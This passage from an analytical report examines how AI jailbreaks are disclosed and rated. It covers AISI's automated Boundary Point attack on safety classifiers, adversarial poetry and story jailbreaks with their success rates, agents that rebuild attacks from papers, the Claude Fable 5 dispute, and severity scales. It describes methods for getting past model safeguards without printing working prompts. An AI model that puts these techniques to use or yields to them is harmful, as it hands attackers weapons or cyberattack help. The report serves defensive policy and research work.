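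Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise legal liability as another possible motive. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence, so a company might prefer not to acknowledge a report. This is plausible but unproven, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave recognize that SpaceXAI's silence could just as easily come from a small or disorganized team.

Their recommendations would benefit people in their position, since one finds jailbreaks and the other runs an organization that tests for them. But the quoted contract terms don't depend on their judgment, and the difficulty with transferable jailbreaks follows directly from those terms.

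### Whether jailbreaks are too hard to fix for a reporting program

Google holds that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts," so it excludes them from a program designed for individual bugs. Piao and colleagues found two further reasons in Google's policies: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and fully preventing it may be impossible. OpenAI has similarly argued that problems with models are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

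The point about the user's own session makes sense for the flaws these programs usually handle, such as one customer reading another's email, but not for a request about a weapon, where the people at risk are outside the conversation.

In reply to the point about long-term work, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did in 2024. That works for some known techniques but may not stop unfamiliar ones. FAR.AI's results partly support both sides. Two companies' safeguards withstood every combination in the audit, so strong protection against known techniques is achievable. But Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, which is the kind of sustained work Google describes.

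Even so, Google could accept detailed reports without promising a complete fix or paying for them. Rejecting them makes long-term work on the problem harder, because the team would need new examples throughout and outsiders could supply some of them.

### Sharing between companies, CERT/CC and FLARE-AI

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to share jailbreak data and fixes through it routinely and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, a finder who reports a template to only one member can't assume that it will reach the rest.

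CERT/CC offers an independent route for reports, and its 2025 notes show that it will handle jailbreaks that affect several companies. However, Longpre and colleagues report that few AI researchers know about it. They compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports and that the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Developers told them that a report often needs more than a model's name, because the same model can appear in many products, versions and modes. Kimi K2.5's results support this, since they varied with the reasoning setting.

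Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a finder could fill in one form instead of a dozen. The form begins with a few questions about the type of problem, then shows only the fields that apply. Six fields are mandatory, and a detailed report can use up to 30. The program turns the answers into a standard file that other software can read, and suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. The finder can choose among them, or download the file and send it themselves.

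Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, wrote that the tool launched on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration, delivering reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. They estimated that notifying a dozen organizations through each one's own form could take a day or more, so the tool would save considerable time once the other connections worked.

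One of its connections leads to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts and the university's AI security response team review the report and, if they think it warrants the effort, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the response team, said they could also issue vulnerability notes and CVE numbers, and look for the same weakness across several products, which someone who finds a problem in one model usually doesn't do. Under CVE's rules, a jailbreak is much more likely to get a note than a CVE number.

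FLARE-AI makes it easier to send a report but can't make companies answer, and most of the companies that CERT/CC notified in 2025 gave it no statement. Sending one file to many places is also risky if the file contains a working template, because the suggested recipients may include incident databases, which exist to make problems public. A finder would do better to give those databases a general description and send the template only to the developers and a trusted coordinator.

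### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to take over the work that he had to do himself. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* describes an earlier proposal for something similar, a "Disclosure Coordination Center." In the 2026 version, the clearinghouse would handle a jailbreak in four steps:

1. It accepts reports throughout the year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are. Reporters agree to a limited form of confidentiality.
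2. It grades the jailbreak's severity by a standard that all the leading developers helped write. Outside specialists check whether dangerous-looking answers would actually work.
3. It tells every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets a limited embargo that gives the developers reasonable time for a fix. It also helps them share defenses, for instance by storing data that they can use to train classifiers.
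4. When the embargo ends, it helps the finder publish with credit and pays a reward from money the developers contribute. It also publishes how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

For Barton-Cooper's template, this would have replaced months of searching for contacts with one submission. SecureBio's biologist could have reviewed the answers as part of the process instead of as a separate favor or project. Developers would have received the same information on the same day, and the public would eventually have learned which ones responded.

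The third step would need more detail before it could work for a family. Someone has to decide which developers are affected, and testing a template on 23 models at two reasoning settings takes money and access. The clearinghouse would also have to decide what counts as a fix. An embargo that lasted until no variant worked might never end, but if it ended when the reported template stopped working, Grok 4.5 would have counted as fixed despite the hundreds of combinations FAR.AI found. A fixed publication date would avoid this problem, provided the clearinghouse could postpone it for an unusually dangerous case and had to explain why.

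Open models are a harder case. Their developers can improve the next version but can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, as FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test*. The clearinghouse could still warn companies that host those models, since they can add their own filters. The template would remain dangerous on the downloaded copies, which is a good reason never to publish its full text.

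A central store of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for thieves. Developers who pay for the rewards might try to influence the grades. After the US order over Claude Fable 5, companies might hesitate to agree to have governments notified automatically. The fourth step could partly offset their reluctance, because a company that refused to take part would still appear in the published figures.

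CERT/CC already has some of what this role requires, but it would need specialists to grade harmful answers and money for rewards and regular retests. Before then, the companies could amend their nondisclosure agreements to let finders send a transferable jailbreak to CERT/CC and to every other affected developer.

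## Boundary Point Jailbreaking, 2026: how risky it is to describe a method

Barton-Cooper withheld his template but named the techniques in it. Many finders do something similar, because a description seems safer to publish than a prompt anyone can paste. But a description of how to find new prompts may help attackers for much longer than a single prompt, which a company can often block within days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to weigh these risks in February 2026. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) presented an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks for models protected by safety classifiers.

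The researchers, all at AISI, tried it on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and on the classifier that screens requests to GPT-5, using questions about biological misuse. Both companies confirmed that they knew of no earlier successful, fully automated attack of this kind. Finding a jailbreak cost about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's, but it took 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively, and the classifiers flagged many of them. AISI used accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary user would probably have lost access. The method had also taken months to develop.

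### What AISI shared and what it withheld

Davies and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack at least six weeks before publication. They had tested OpenAI's classifier in early November 2025 and Anthropic's as it stood in late November, so neither company can have had the results for much more than three months by publication. Both reproduced the attack with AISI's help and were still working on mitigations when the paper appeared. AISI's announcement, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, says both had developed measures aimed specifically at this attack, but gives no figures for how well they work.

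The public paper explains the core idea, outlines the program and gives a mathematical argument for why it works. AISI withheld the code and the jailbreaks it found for the two commercial systems. It also withheld improvements that make the search faster and more stable, and the handwritten jailbreak it used to overcome the models' own training to refuse. Davies and colleagues say readers don't need these details to understand the method. They printed one string the method produced, but only for a simple classifier they had set up as a test.

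Zou and colleagues did almost the opposite in 2023, when they withheld some suffix strings but published the program that generates them.

### Whether an engineer could rebuild the attack

Finders who publish a description of a jailbreak usually have to guess how hard it would be to use. Davies and colleagues tested the difficulty by watching experienced research engineers try to implement Boundary Point Jailbreaking from the public paper. They concluded that a successful attack on a real system would take substantial further research and development.

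Other finders would do well to copy this check, but AISI reported too little about it for readers to judge the result. Davies and colleagues don't say how many engineers took part, how long they tried, how far they got or whether they used AI coding tools. These details matter because far more engineers will read the paper than could take part in any such test. If five engineers had each tried for two weeks and failed, as many as 45 percent of similar engineers might still succeed in that time, at 95 percent confidence. One success is enough to spread the attack if that person shares the results.

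According to AISI's announcement, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's assistance. Someone without that help would presumably need longer. That would stop most people, but a government or a well-funded group could easily assign a skilled engineer to the work for several weeks. AISI points out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who would struggle to implement the method and might have less time and money.

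By June 2026, outside researchers had used the published paper to build their own version of the attack for *TukaBench* (2026), a test of jailbreaks in African languages. Their version appears to be much simpler than AISI's, since it works on each harmful request separately instead of looking for a universal jailbreak. The public text was enough to build a reduced version under the same name, but this doesn't show that outsiders can repeat AISI's results on commercial classifiers.

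### Three reasons for publishing

Davies and colleagues argue that no company can simply patch the weakness, because the method exploits basic properties of classifiers. Defenders of many kinds of AI system therefore need to know about it.

Anthropic researchers later found strong evidence that the weakness is hard to patch. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got 135 jailbreak strings from a single run of the method against the company's deployed classifiers. They tried strings from this set on 25 harmful biology requests to each of three Claude models. Between 92 and 100 percent of the attempts got past the latest deployed classifier, depending on the model. The study appeared in May, at least four months after AISI told Anthropic about the attack. It tested only the classifier, so it can't show whether Anthropic would have noticed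 the search and banned the account.

The jailbreak also didn't make the answers much worse, whereas some attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers had. With AISI's method, Claude Opus 4.6 lost only about 2 percent of its accuracy at its highest reasoning setting. Zhu and colleagues concluded that companies should not count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse.

As with the suffix attacks, the lack of a patch makes a long embargo less useful, but it also means the description will remain useful to attackers, so it is not in itself a reason to publish. The argument about other defenders is more convincing, because they can't prepare for an attack they haven't heard of. Microsoft, Meta and Sangfor also offer filters for AI systems, and AISI mentions notifying only the two companies whose systems it tested.

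AISI also argues that the core idea is natural enough for sophisticated attackers to be exploring something similar already. Zou and colleagues made much the same case for publishing in 2023. The argument has some support here, because AISI's method combines ideas from older published research. But people had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, some for large rewards, and neither company knew of anyone who had automated the whole process, which took AISI's own experts months.

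If sophisticated attackers do have a similar method, they learn little from the paper. It most helps people who could build the method but would not have thought of it, or would not have believed it could beat such strong defenses. Withholding the code doesn't stop them from learning this from the paper.

CNAS credits the method with starting a new era of easier jailbreak discovery. It notes that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. However, AISI has the full method and an experienced team, so its speed is weak evidence of what others can do with the public paper.

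The remaining reason is that the research suggests a defense. Davies and colleagues recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a system that judges each conversation separately is unlikely to stop the attack. This is the best of the three reasons, because the attack's search triggers so many blocks that a watchful company has a good chance to intervene.

AISI could have given that advice in a paragraph, without explaining the method. Anthropic had already said in 2025 that it would normally watch for people who repeatedly triggered its classifiers. But a company deciding whether to pay for such monitoring is more likely to act on a demonstration than on general advice, and the description helps its engineers work out which patterns to look for. The advice is less useful for open filters, which people can run on their own computers without being monitored.

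Overall, AISI's decision was reasonable. It gave the affected companies time to reproduce the attack, withheld the parts that would have saved an attacker the most work, and published a finding that other defenders could use. Unlike Microsoft and HiddenLayer, it had no product to sell, although it did use the announcement to recruit for its testing team. However, the decision depends heavily on the engineers' check, and readers have to take the result on trust.

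### Adversarial poetry: publishing the idea without the prompts

AISI could withhold the difficult parts of its method, but some methods have none. In November 2025, a group of researchers in Rome announced that models often answer harmful requests written as poems, and anyone who reads that description knows the technique.

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 20 handwritten poems in English and Italian on 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62 percent of the poems drew harmful answers, ranging from none with GPT-5 nano to all 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

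The researchers wanted to check whether the effect depended on their own writing, so they had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons test into verse. The table shows the average share that got harmful answers from some of the companies' models.

| Company | Plain requests | The same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
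| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All nine companies | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The technique worked on many subjects, but it worked better on some models than on others. The low figures for OpenAI and Anthropic show that a developer can make a model fairly resistant to machine-written poems, although handwritten poems worked better against both companies' larger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, gave harmful answers to 45 percent of the handwritten poems.

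Bisconti and colleagues named the idea and outlined how they had converted the requests into poems, but did not print those poems. They published a harmless one about baking a cake to show the structure. Farrant (2025) reports in *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* that they withheld the originals because people could easily replicate them. Before publication, they had offered all the companies the full set, but only Anthropic had replied.

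Ease of replication is a strange reason for withholding the poems, because if anyone can write such a poem, keeping twenty of them private prevents little. It does stop people from copying the most successful examples, and it keeps some explicit requests for dangerous information out of print. Another reason for withholding test prompts, given in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, is that developers could train on published ones and improve their scores without making their models more robust. That reason is weaker for the poems, because the researchers had already offered them to the developers.

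The idea remained useful for months. In January 2026, the follow-up *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* used stories instead of poems and succeeded 71.3 percent of the time across 26 models. Anthropic's models gave harmful answers 47.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 30 percent for the handwritten poems. In April, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in a range of literary and scholarly styles for *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. The rewritten requests succeeded 55.75 percent of the time across 31 models, compared with 3.84 percent for the originals. The wider family clearly still worked, though these overall figures don't show whether any company had dealt with poetry in particular.

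Developers need the description because a company that received only the twenty poems might have trained its models to recognize harmful verse and remained exposed to stories. In The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, Piercosma Bisconti calls poetry "just one example" of how a change of style can get past safeguards. Developers can learn from that explanation to test many styles, though attackers can learn the same thing.

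### Comparing prompts and descriptions in user-days

One argument that publishing a prompt is more hazardous than describing a method is that using a prompt takes no skill. Thousands of people may try it on the day it appears. But the company can see it too, and can usually block a single text quickly. The Irish Times reports that some people hoard their jailbreaks so that companies won't fix the flaw before they can use it, which suggests that they expect a publicized jailbreak to stop working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

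A description of a method is useful to fewer people than a single prompt, but for longer. One way to compare them is by user-days, the number of people who can use each multiplied by the number of days it works. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

| Publication | People who can use it | Days it works | User-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, blocked after a week | 10,000 | 7 | 70,000 |
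| Description that few people can use | 50 | 365 | 18,250 |
| Description that ten times as many can use | 500 | 365 | 182,500 |

If 50 users could rebuild the method, the prompt creates almost four times as much exposure as the description, but if 500 could, the description creates more than twice as much as the prompt. The two are equal at about 192 users (70,000 ÷ 365), so a fairly small error in estimating how many could rebuild the method can reverse the comparison.

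How long a prompt keeps working matters as much. If the company took 30 days to block it, the total would rise to 300,000 user-days, more than in either of the description examples. Companies sometimes deliberately leave a weakness unfixed. The Irish Times describes a simple way to get Claude to attack computer networks. It still worked weeks after the security company LayerX reported it to Anthropic. Blocking it could also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defenses.

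Counting user-days also treats every user as equally dangerous. Most people who paste a jailbreak are probably curious, while someone who spends weeks rebuilding a method may have a serious purpose. If each of the 50 users able to rebuild the method were four times as likely to cause harm as a typical user of the prompt, the description's weighted total would be 73,000 user-days, slightly more than the prompt's.

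The comparison should count only the exposure that publication adds. If someone else would have published the same method 90 days later, the 500 able users would account for 45,000 additional user-days instead of 182,500. The result therefore depends heavily on AISI's claim that others were probably close to the idea, and better evidence for that claim would be useful.

An able user can also pass jailbreaks on to people without the skill to find them. Zhu and colleagues got 135 strings from one run, so a working method could quickly replace any string that a company blocked. A count of the people helped by a description of the method should therefore include some of those who would use the strings.

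### AI agents that turn papers into attacks

AI systems can now do much of the work of turning a description into a usable attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that read a paper about a jailbreak, write a program from it and check the result. The agents reproduced 30 published attacks, in an average of 28 minutes per attack.

For eight of the attacks, the agents had no usable code from the original researchers and worked only from the paper. On average, their versions' success rates were between four and five percentage points lower than the papers had reported. A person with access to similar agents could therefore get most of a technique's effect from the text while understanding little about it.

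Fang and colleagues also measured how much the original code helps. On five attacks, the agents' versions succeeded 66.5 percent of the time when the agents had only the paper and 86.3 percent when they also had the code. The code added about 5 percentage points for a simple template and 49 for a much more complicated method. Withholding code therefore does little to keep others from reproducing a simple technique, but it can be worthwhile for a complicated one like AISI's.

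AISI's method was not among the 30, so these results don't show that agents could rebuild it. Many papers on jailbreaks print their templates, so the agents often had more to work with than a general description. The attacks had mostly targeted older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On the newer GPT-5.1, the agents' versions succeeded 29.5 percent of the time on average, and six of them never worked. But the agents ran on models from 2025, and better models should need less detail from the text. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier.

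The number of people able to use AISI's method can grow after publication, even if nobody releases anything more, because coding tools improve. The engineers who tried to rebuild the method in early 2026 might do better with later tools. AISI could repeat its check with the newest tools, but it can't withdraw the paper if the result changes.

People can also learn from one another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A group like that needs only one person who can understand a description and teach it.

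The number of people who can use a description of a method also depends on the model they attack. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. If only 50 people could use a description against the better-protected model, thousands might be able to use it against the other.

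### When each form is more hazardous

MLCommons proposes asking whether a publication merely documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. It treated its own publication decisions as irreversible and judged them by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. By that standard, the risk of publication depends first on whether the prompt reveals how it works.

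If a prompt reveals the technique behind it, publishing the prompt is at least as hazardous as publishing a description of the technique, because readers get both, as they did with HiddenLayer's template. Publishing the prompt adds little hazard for adversarial poetry, because a reader who knows the idea can write a poem or ask a model for one. It adds much more for Barton-Cooper's template, where the difficult part was finding a combination that worked.

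A published prompt is most dangerous when nobody can block it quickly enough. This can happen because it works on open models, the company doesn't respond to reports, or a fix would stop too much legitimate work. If a single answer could cause severe harm, even a week of exposure may be too long.

Describing a method can be riskier than publishing a prompt that doesn't reveal it. The strings AISI's method produces look like nonsense, as adversarial suffixes do, so a published string is of little use to readers once a company blocks it. The description is then the greater risk if enough people or AI agents can rebuild the method from it, the method keeps working after companies respond, and others would not soon have found it anyway. Publishing the description is also harder to justify when a short warning would have helped defenders just as much.

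AISI's description probably did not meet all these conditions in February 2026, because few readers could have rebuilt the method and companies could ban the accounts of anyone who tried it. It could meet them later if coding agents can supply the missing details and companies fail to detect the search.

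## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak, 2026: fixing and rating one technique

Finders who decide how much to publish, as AISI did, first have to judge how serious their jailbreak is. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak was, and the government restricted two of Anthropic's models before they had settled it. The episode led to a fix for one technique and a draft scale for rating others.

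### From release to restriction in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic limited it to a small number of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model.

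Researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards, and their findings reached US officials within days. CNAS writes that officials also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

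On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes these organizations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### What was in dispute

The government said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak, supported only by verbal evidence. The government's position, as CNAS quotes it, gave a reason to trust the source but little idea of how much harm the jailbreak could do. If Anthropic had only a verbal account at first, it had little to reproduce or to test a fix against.

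Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic said the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Security teams call such code a proof of concept and often use it to understand and fix flaws. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said such code was the main worry, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

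Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the findings and also thought the government had overreacted. According to Axios, she wrote that the prompts supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation. Willison (2026) quotes her argument that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Anthropic had given her the report to get her opinion, but she said the company was not paying her.

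This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little to what attackers already had, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but the technique might also have worked for vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can find. Testing this would require trying the technique on much harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the only tests it describes compare models on the examples in the report.

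Anthropic's own rules also lend some support to the government's concern. In a fuller account of Fable 5's safeguards, published in early July, Anthropic rates finding vulnerabilities as low-risk when other models can already find them. But it rates exploit development as high-risk and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Most of what Amazon found is clearly low-risk by these rules. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, even though weaker models could write it too, so Anthropic seems a little generous in describing the whole finding as routine defensive work.

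Anthropic also defined "jailbreak" in two different ways. In June, an AI researcher separately claimed in public to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. It said the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing despite its own refusals, which did not disable the separate classifiers. In its June 30 announcement, however, Anthropic defined a jailbreak as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. Amazon's finding fits the June 30 definition but probably not the one Anthropic gave SecurityWeek.

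### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

In the same announcement, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three kinds by what they let a user do. Fable 5's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers to these requests, or sometimes to ambiguous ones, but not to the requests Anthropic most wants to block. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of harmful help, and Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate. A universal jailbreak gives access to a whole class of harmful behavior.

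Suppose the publisher of the detective novels tells its chatbot not to discuss the last chapter of any novel, so that it won't reveal the culprit. A minor jailbreak might get the chatbot to describe the weather in that chapter. A narrow one would get it to reveal the culprit in one novel, and a universal one would do so for every novel.

Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be minor. That judgment depends partly on which requests it chose to block. It gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than earlier models, so some requests that needed a jailbreak on Fable 5 would have worked on those models without one. The number of minor jailbreaks can therefore rise just because a company has become more cautious.

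These categories also don't describe the size of a family, since even a minor jailbreak may work with thousands of different wordings.

A jailbreak's category can change as people develop it. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours, then extended the jailbreak to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic still said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably thought AISI's jailbreak covered too few harmful behaviors to qualify. But if testers can extend a jailbreak that quickly, a company should be careful about rating one from its first few examples.

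### What "over 99 percent" covers

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier aimed at the behavior in Amazon's report. It says this classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99 percent of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

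When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so a user who repeated Amazon's requests might still get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervened. Passing requests on makes sense if the aim is to protect only Fable 5's unusual abilities, but the fix may have done little to prevent the outputs that caused the alarm.

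Anthropic did not describe the test behind the figure, say how many prompts it used, or give results for held-out variants, so readers can't tell whether the fix covers the technique or only prompts close to Amazon's. To show with 95 percent confidence that a classifier blocks over 99 percent of a family, a tester would need to try about 300 varied prompts and see no failures. Even then, a 1 percent failure rate would give an attacker with 100 independent attempts a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic's assurance that such answers lack useful detail therefore matters as much as the percentage.

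The fix seems to cover more than Amazon's exact wording. Anthropic says it aimed the classifier at a behavior, and a classifier that recognizes what help a user wants should catch many phrasings of the same request. The extra false alarms also suggest that it blocks a fairly wide range of requests about code. These false alarms partly support Moussouris's argument, since the fix made Fable 5 less useful for some of the defensive work she wanted to protect.

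A classifier aimed at one behavior may miss the same technique when someone uses it to get a different kind of help. For example, if presenting a request as defensive work also got Fable 5 to help with tasks other than finding vulnerabilities, blocking vulnerability requests would not stop those other requests. So the most useful test would vary both the wording and the task.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's testers agree that both are extraordinarily strong. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says that CAISI verified the 99 percent figure. Anthropic's announcement doesn't support that, since it mentions only CAISI's overall opinion.

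*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5's safeguards held when FAR.AI tested them after the fix. That audit looked for universal jailbreaks, so it can't show whether a narrow technique like Amazon's still worked. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Some way past the new classifier must therefore exist, but the proof doesn't show how hard it is to find, which is what a developer needs to measure.

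### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the lack of an agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity had made the dispute worse. Developers did not know which findings to treat as urgent, and governments did not know when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The company outlined four criteria on June 30 and published a longer draft in early July.

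The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Help that public tools or weaker models already give | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
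| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does an attacker who knows the technique still have to do? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeping it confidential | A technique that is already public, or might as well be |

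Capability gain measures how useful the model's answers are to an attacker. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works. Ease of weaponization instead measures how skilled the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that took an expert prompter weeks to apply could therefore score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

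The assessor adds the four scores to get a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak informational.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a common database attack, of the kind found in tutorials, is CJS-0.

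An assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produces even one very dangerous output, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Other reasons include that no fix is likely soon, or that the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other known problems.

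Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, to show that the first axis, capability gain, depends on what attackers' other tools can already do. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021 would have scored high, since Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it then. The same result today would score zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

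A rating on this scale therefore needs a date. Under the floor rule, assessors can't use discretion to lower a score, but a later assessment can still come out lower because other tools have caught up. It can also come out higher without any change to the technique, which scores zero for discoverability while it is confidential and gets the full score once someone, including its finder, publishes it.

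By these rules, the technique Amazon reported would probably be rated CJS-0, since other models could do everything in the report. Scoring would stop after the first axis, so the number of working prompts in the family would make no difference. The rating's accuracy depends on how well the assessor knows what the whole family can do. If a later test showed that the technique also worked for vulnerabilities no other model could find, its capability gain would no longer be zero and the rating could rise sharply.

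### How CNAS and 0DIN count

Four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria, CNAS proposed that the US government judge jailbreaks on four axes. Universality is how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting help is, and is lower for capabilities people can already get elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

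CNAS gives no formula for combining these into one score. It wants the government to match its response to the overall assessment. The options range from patching the jailbreak to limiting access based on verified identity or cutting off public access.

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program, had published a scoring system a year earlier, mainly to rank submissions. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* rates a jailbreak from 0 to 10:

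JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × S + 0.30 × Q)

V is the share of tested companies whose models are vulnerable, and M is the share of tested models that are vulnerable. S is the share of subjects on which the jailbreak works, and Q is the average quality of the successful answers. The current tests cover illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, and copyrighted text, but not cyberattacks.

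0DIN's first real-world example was Policy Puppetry. Its *Quantifying the Unruly* tested a modified version of HiddenLayer's template on 15 models. Nine gave at least partly useful answers about an illegal drug, four gave answers about a nerve agent, and none reproduced a copyrighted chapter. HiddenLayer had listed a "yes" for all 21 models it tried. The two tests used different models and requests, and HiddenLayer adjusted its template for some models, but 0DIN's results confirm that a "yes" did not mean the template worked reliably across requests.

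Policy Puppetry received a JEF score of 7.06. For its bounty, 0DIN treated five vulnerable companies and ten vulnerable models as the maximum, so that scores would stay comparable as the number of models it tested changed. It has since raised those limits to six companies and 15 models, under which the same test results would score about 6.2. Anyone comparing two JEF scores therefore has to check which version of the rules produced each one.

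Breadth on the CJS scale means the number of harmful tasks a jailbreak unlocks, not the number of models it affects. It is closest to CNAS's universality and to S in 0DIN's formula. The table compares what each scale counts.

| | CJS draft | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the help | Yes, compared with existing tools | Yes | Only the quality of the answers |
| Range of harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Yes, 30 percent of the score |
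| Companies and models affected | No | No | Yes, 40 percent of the score |
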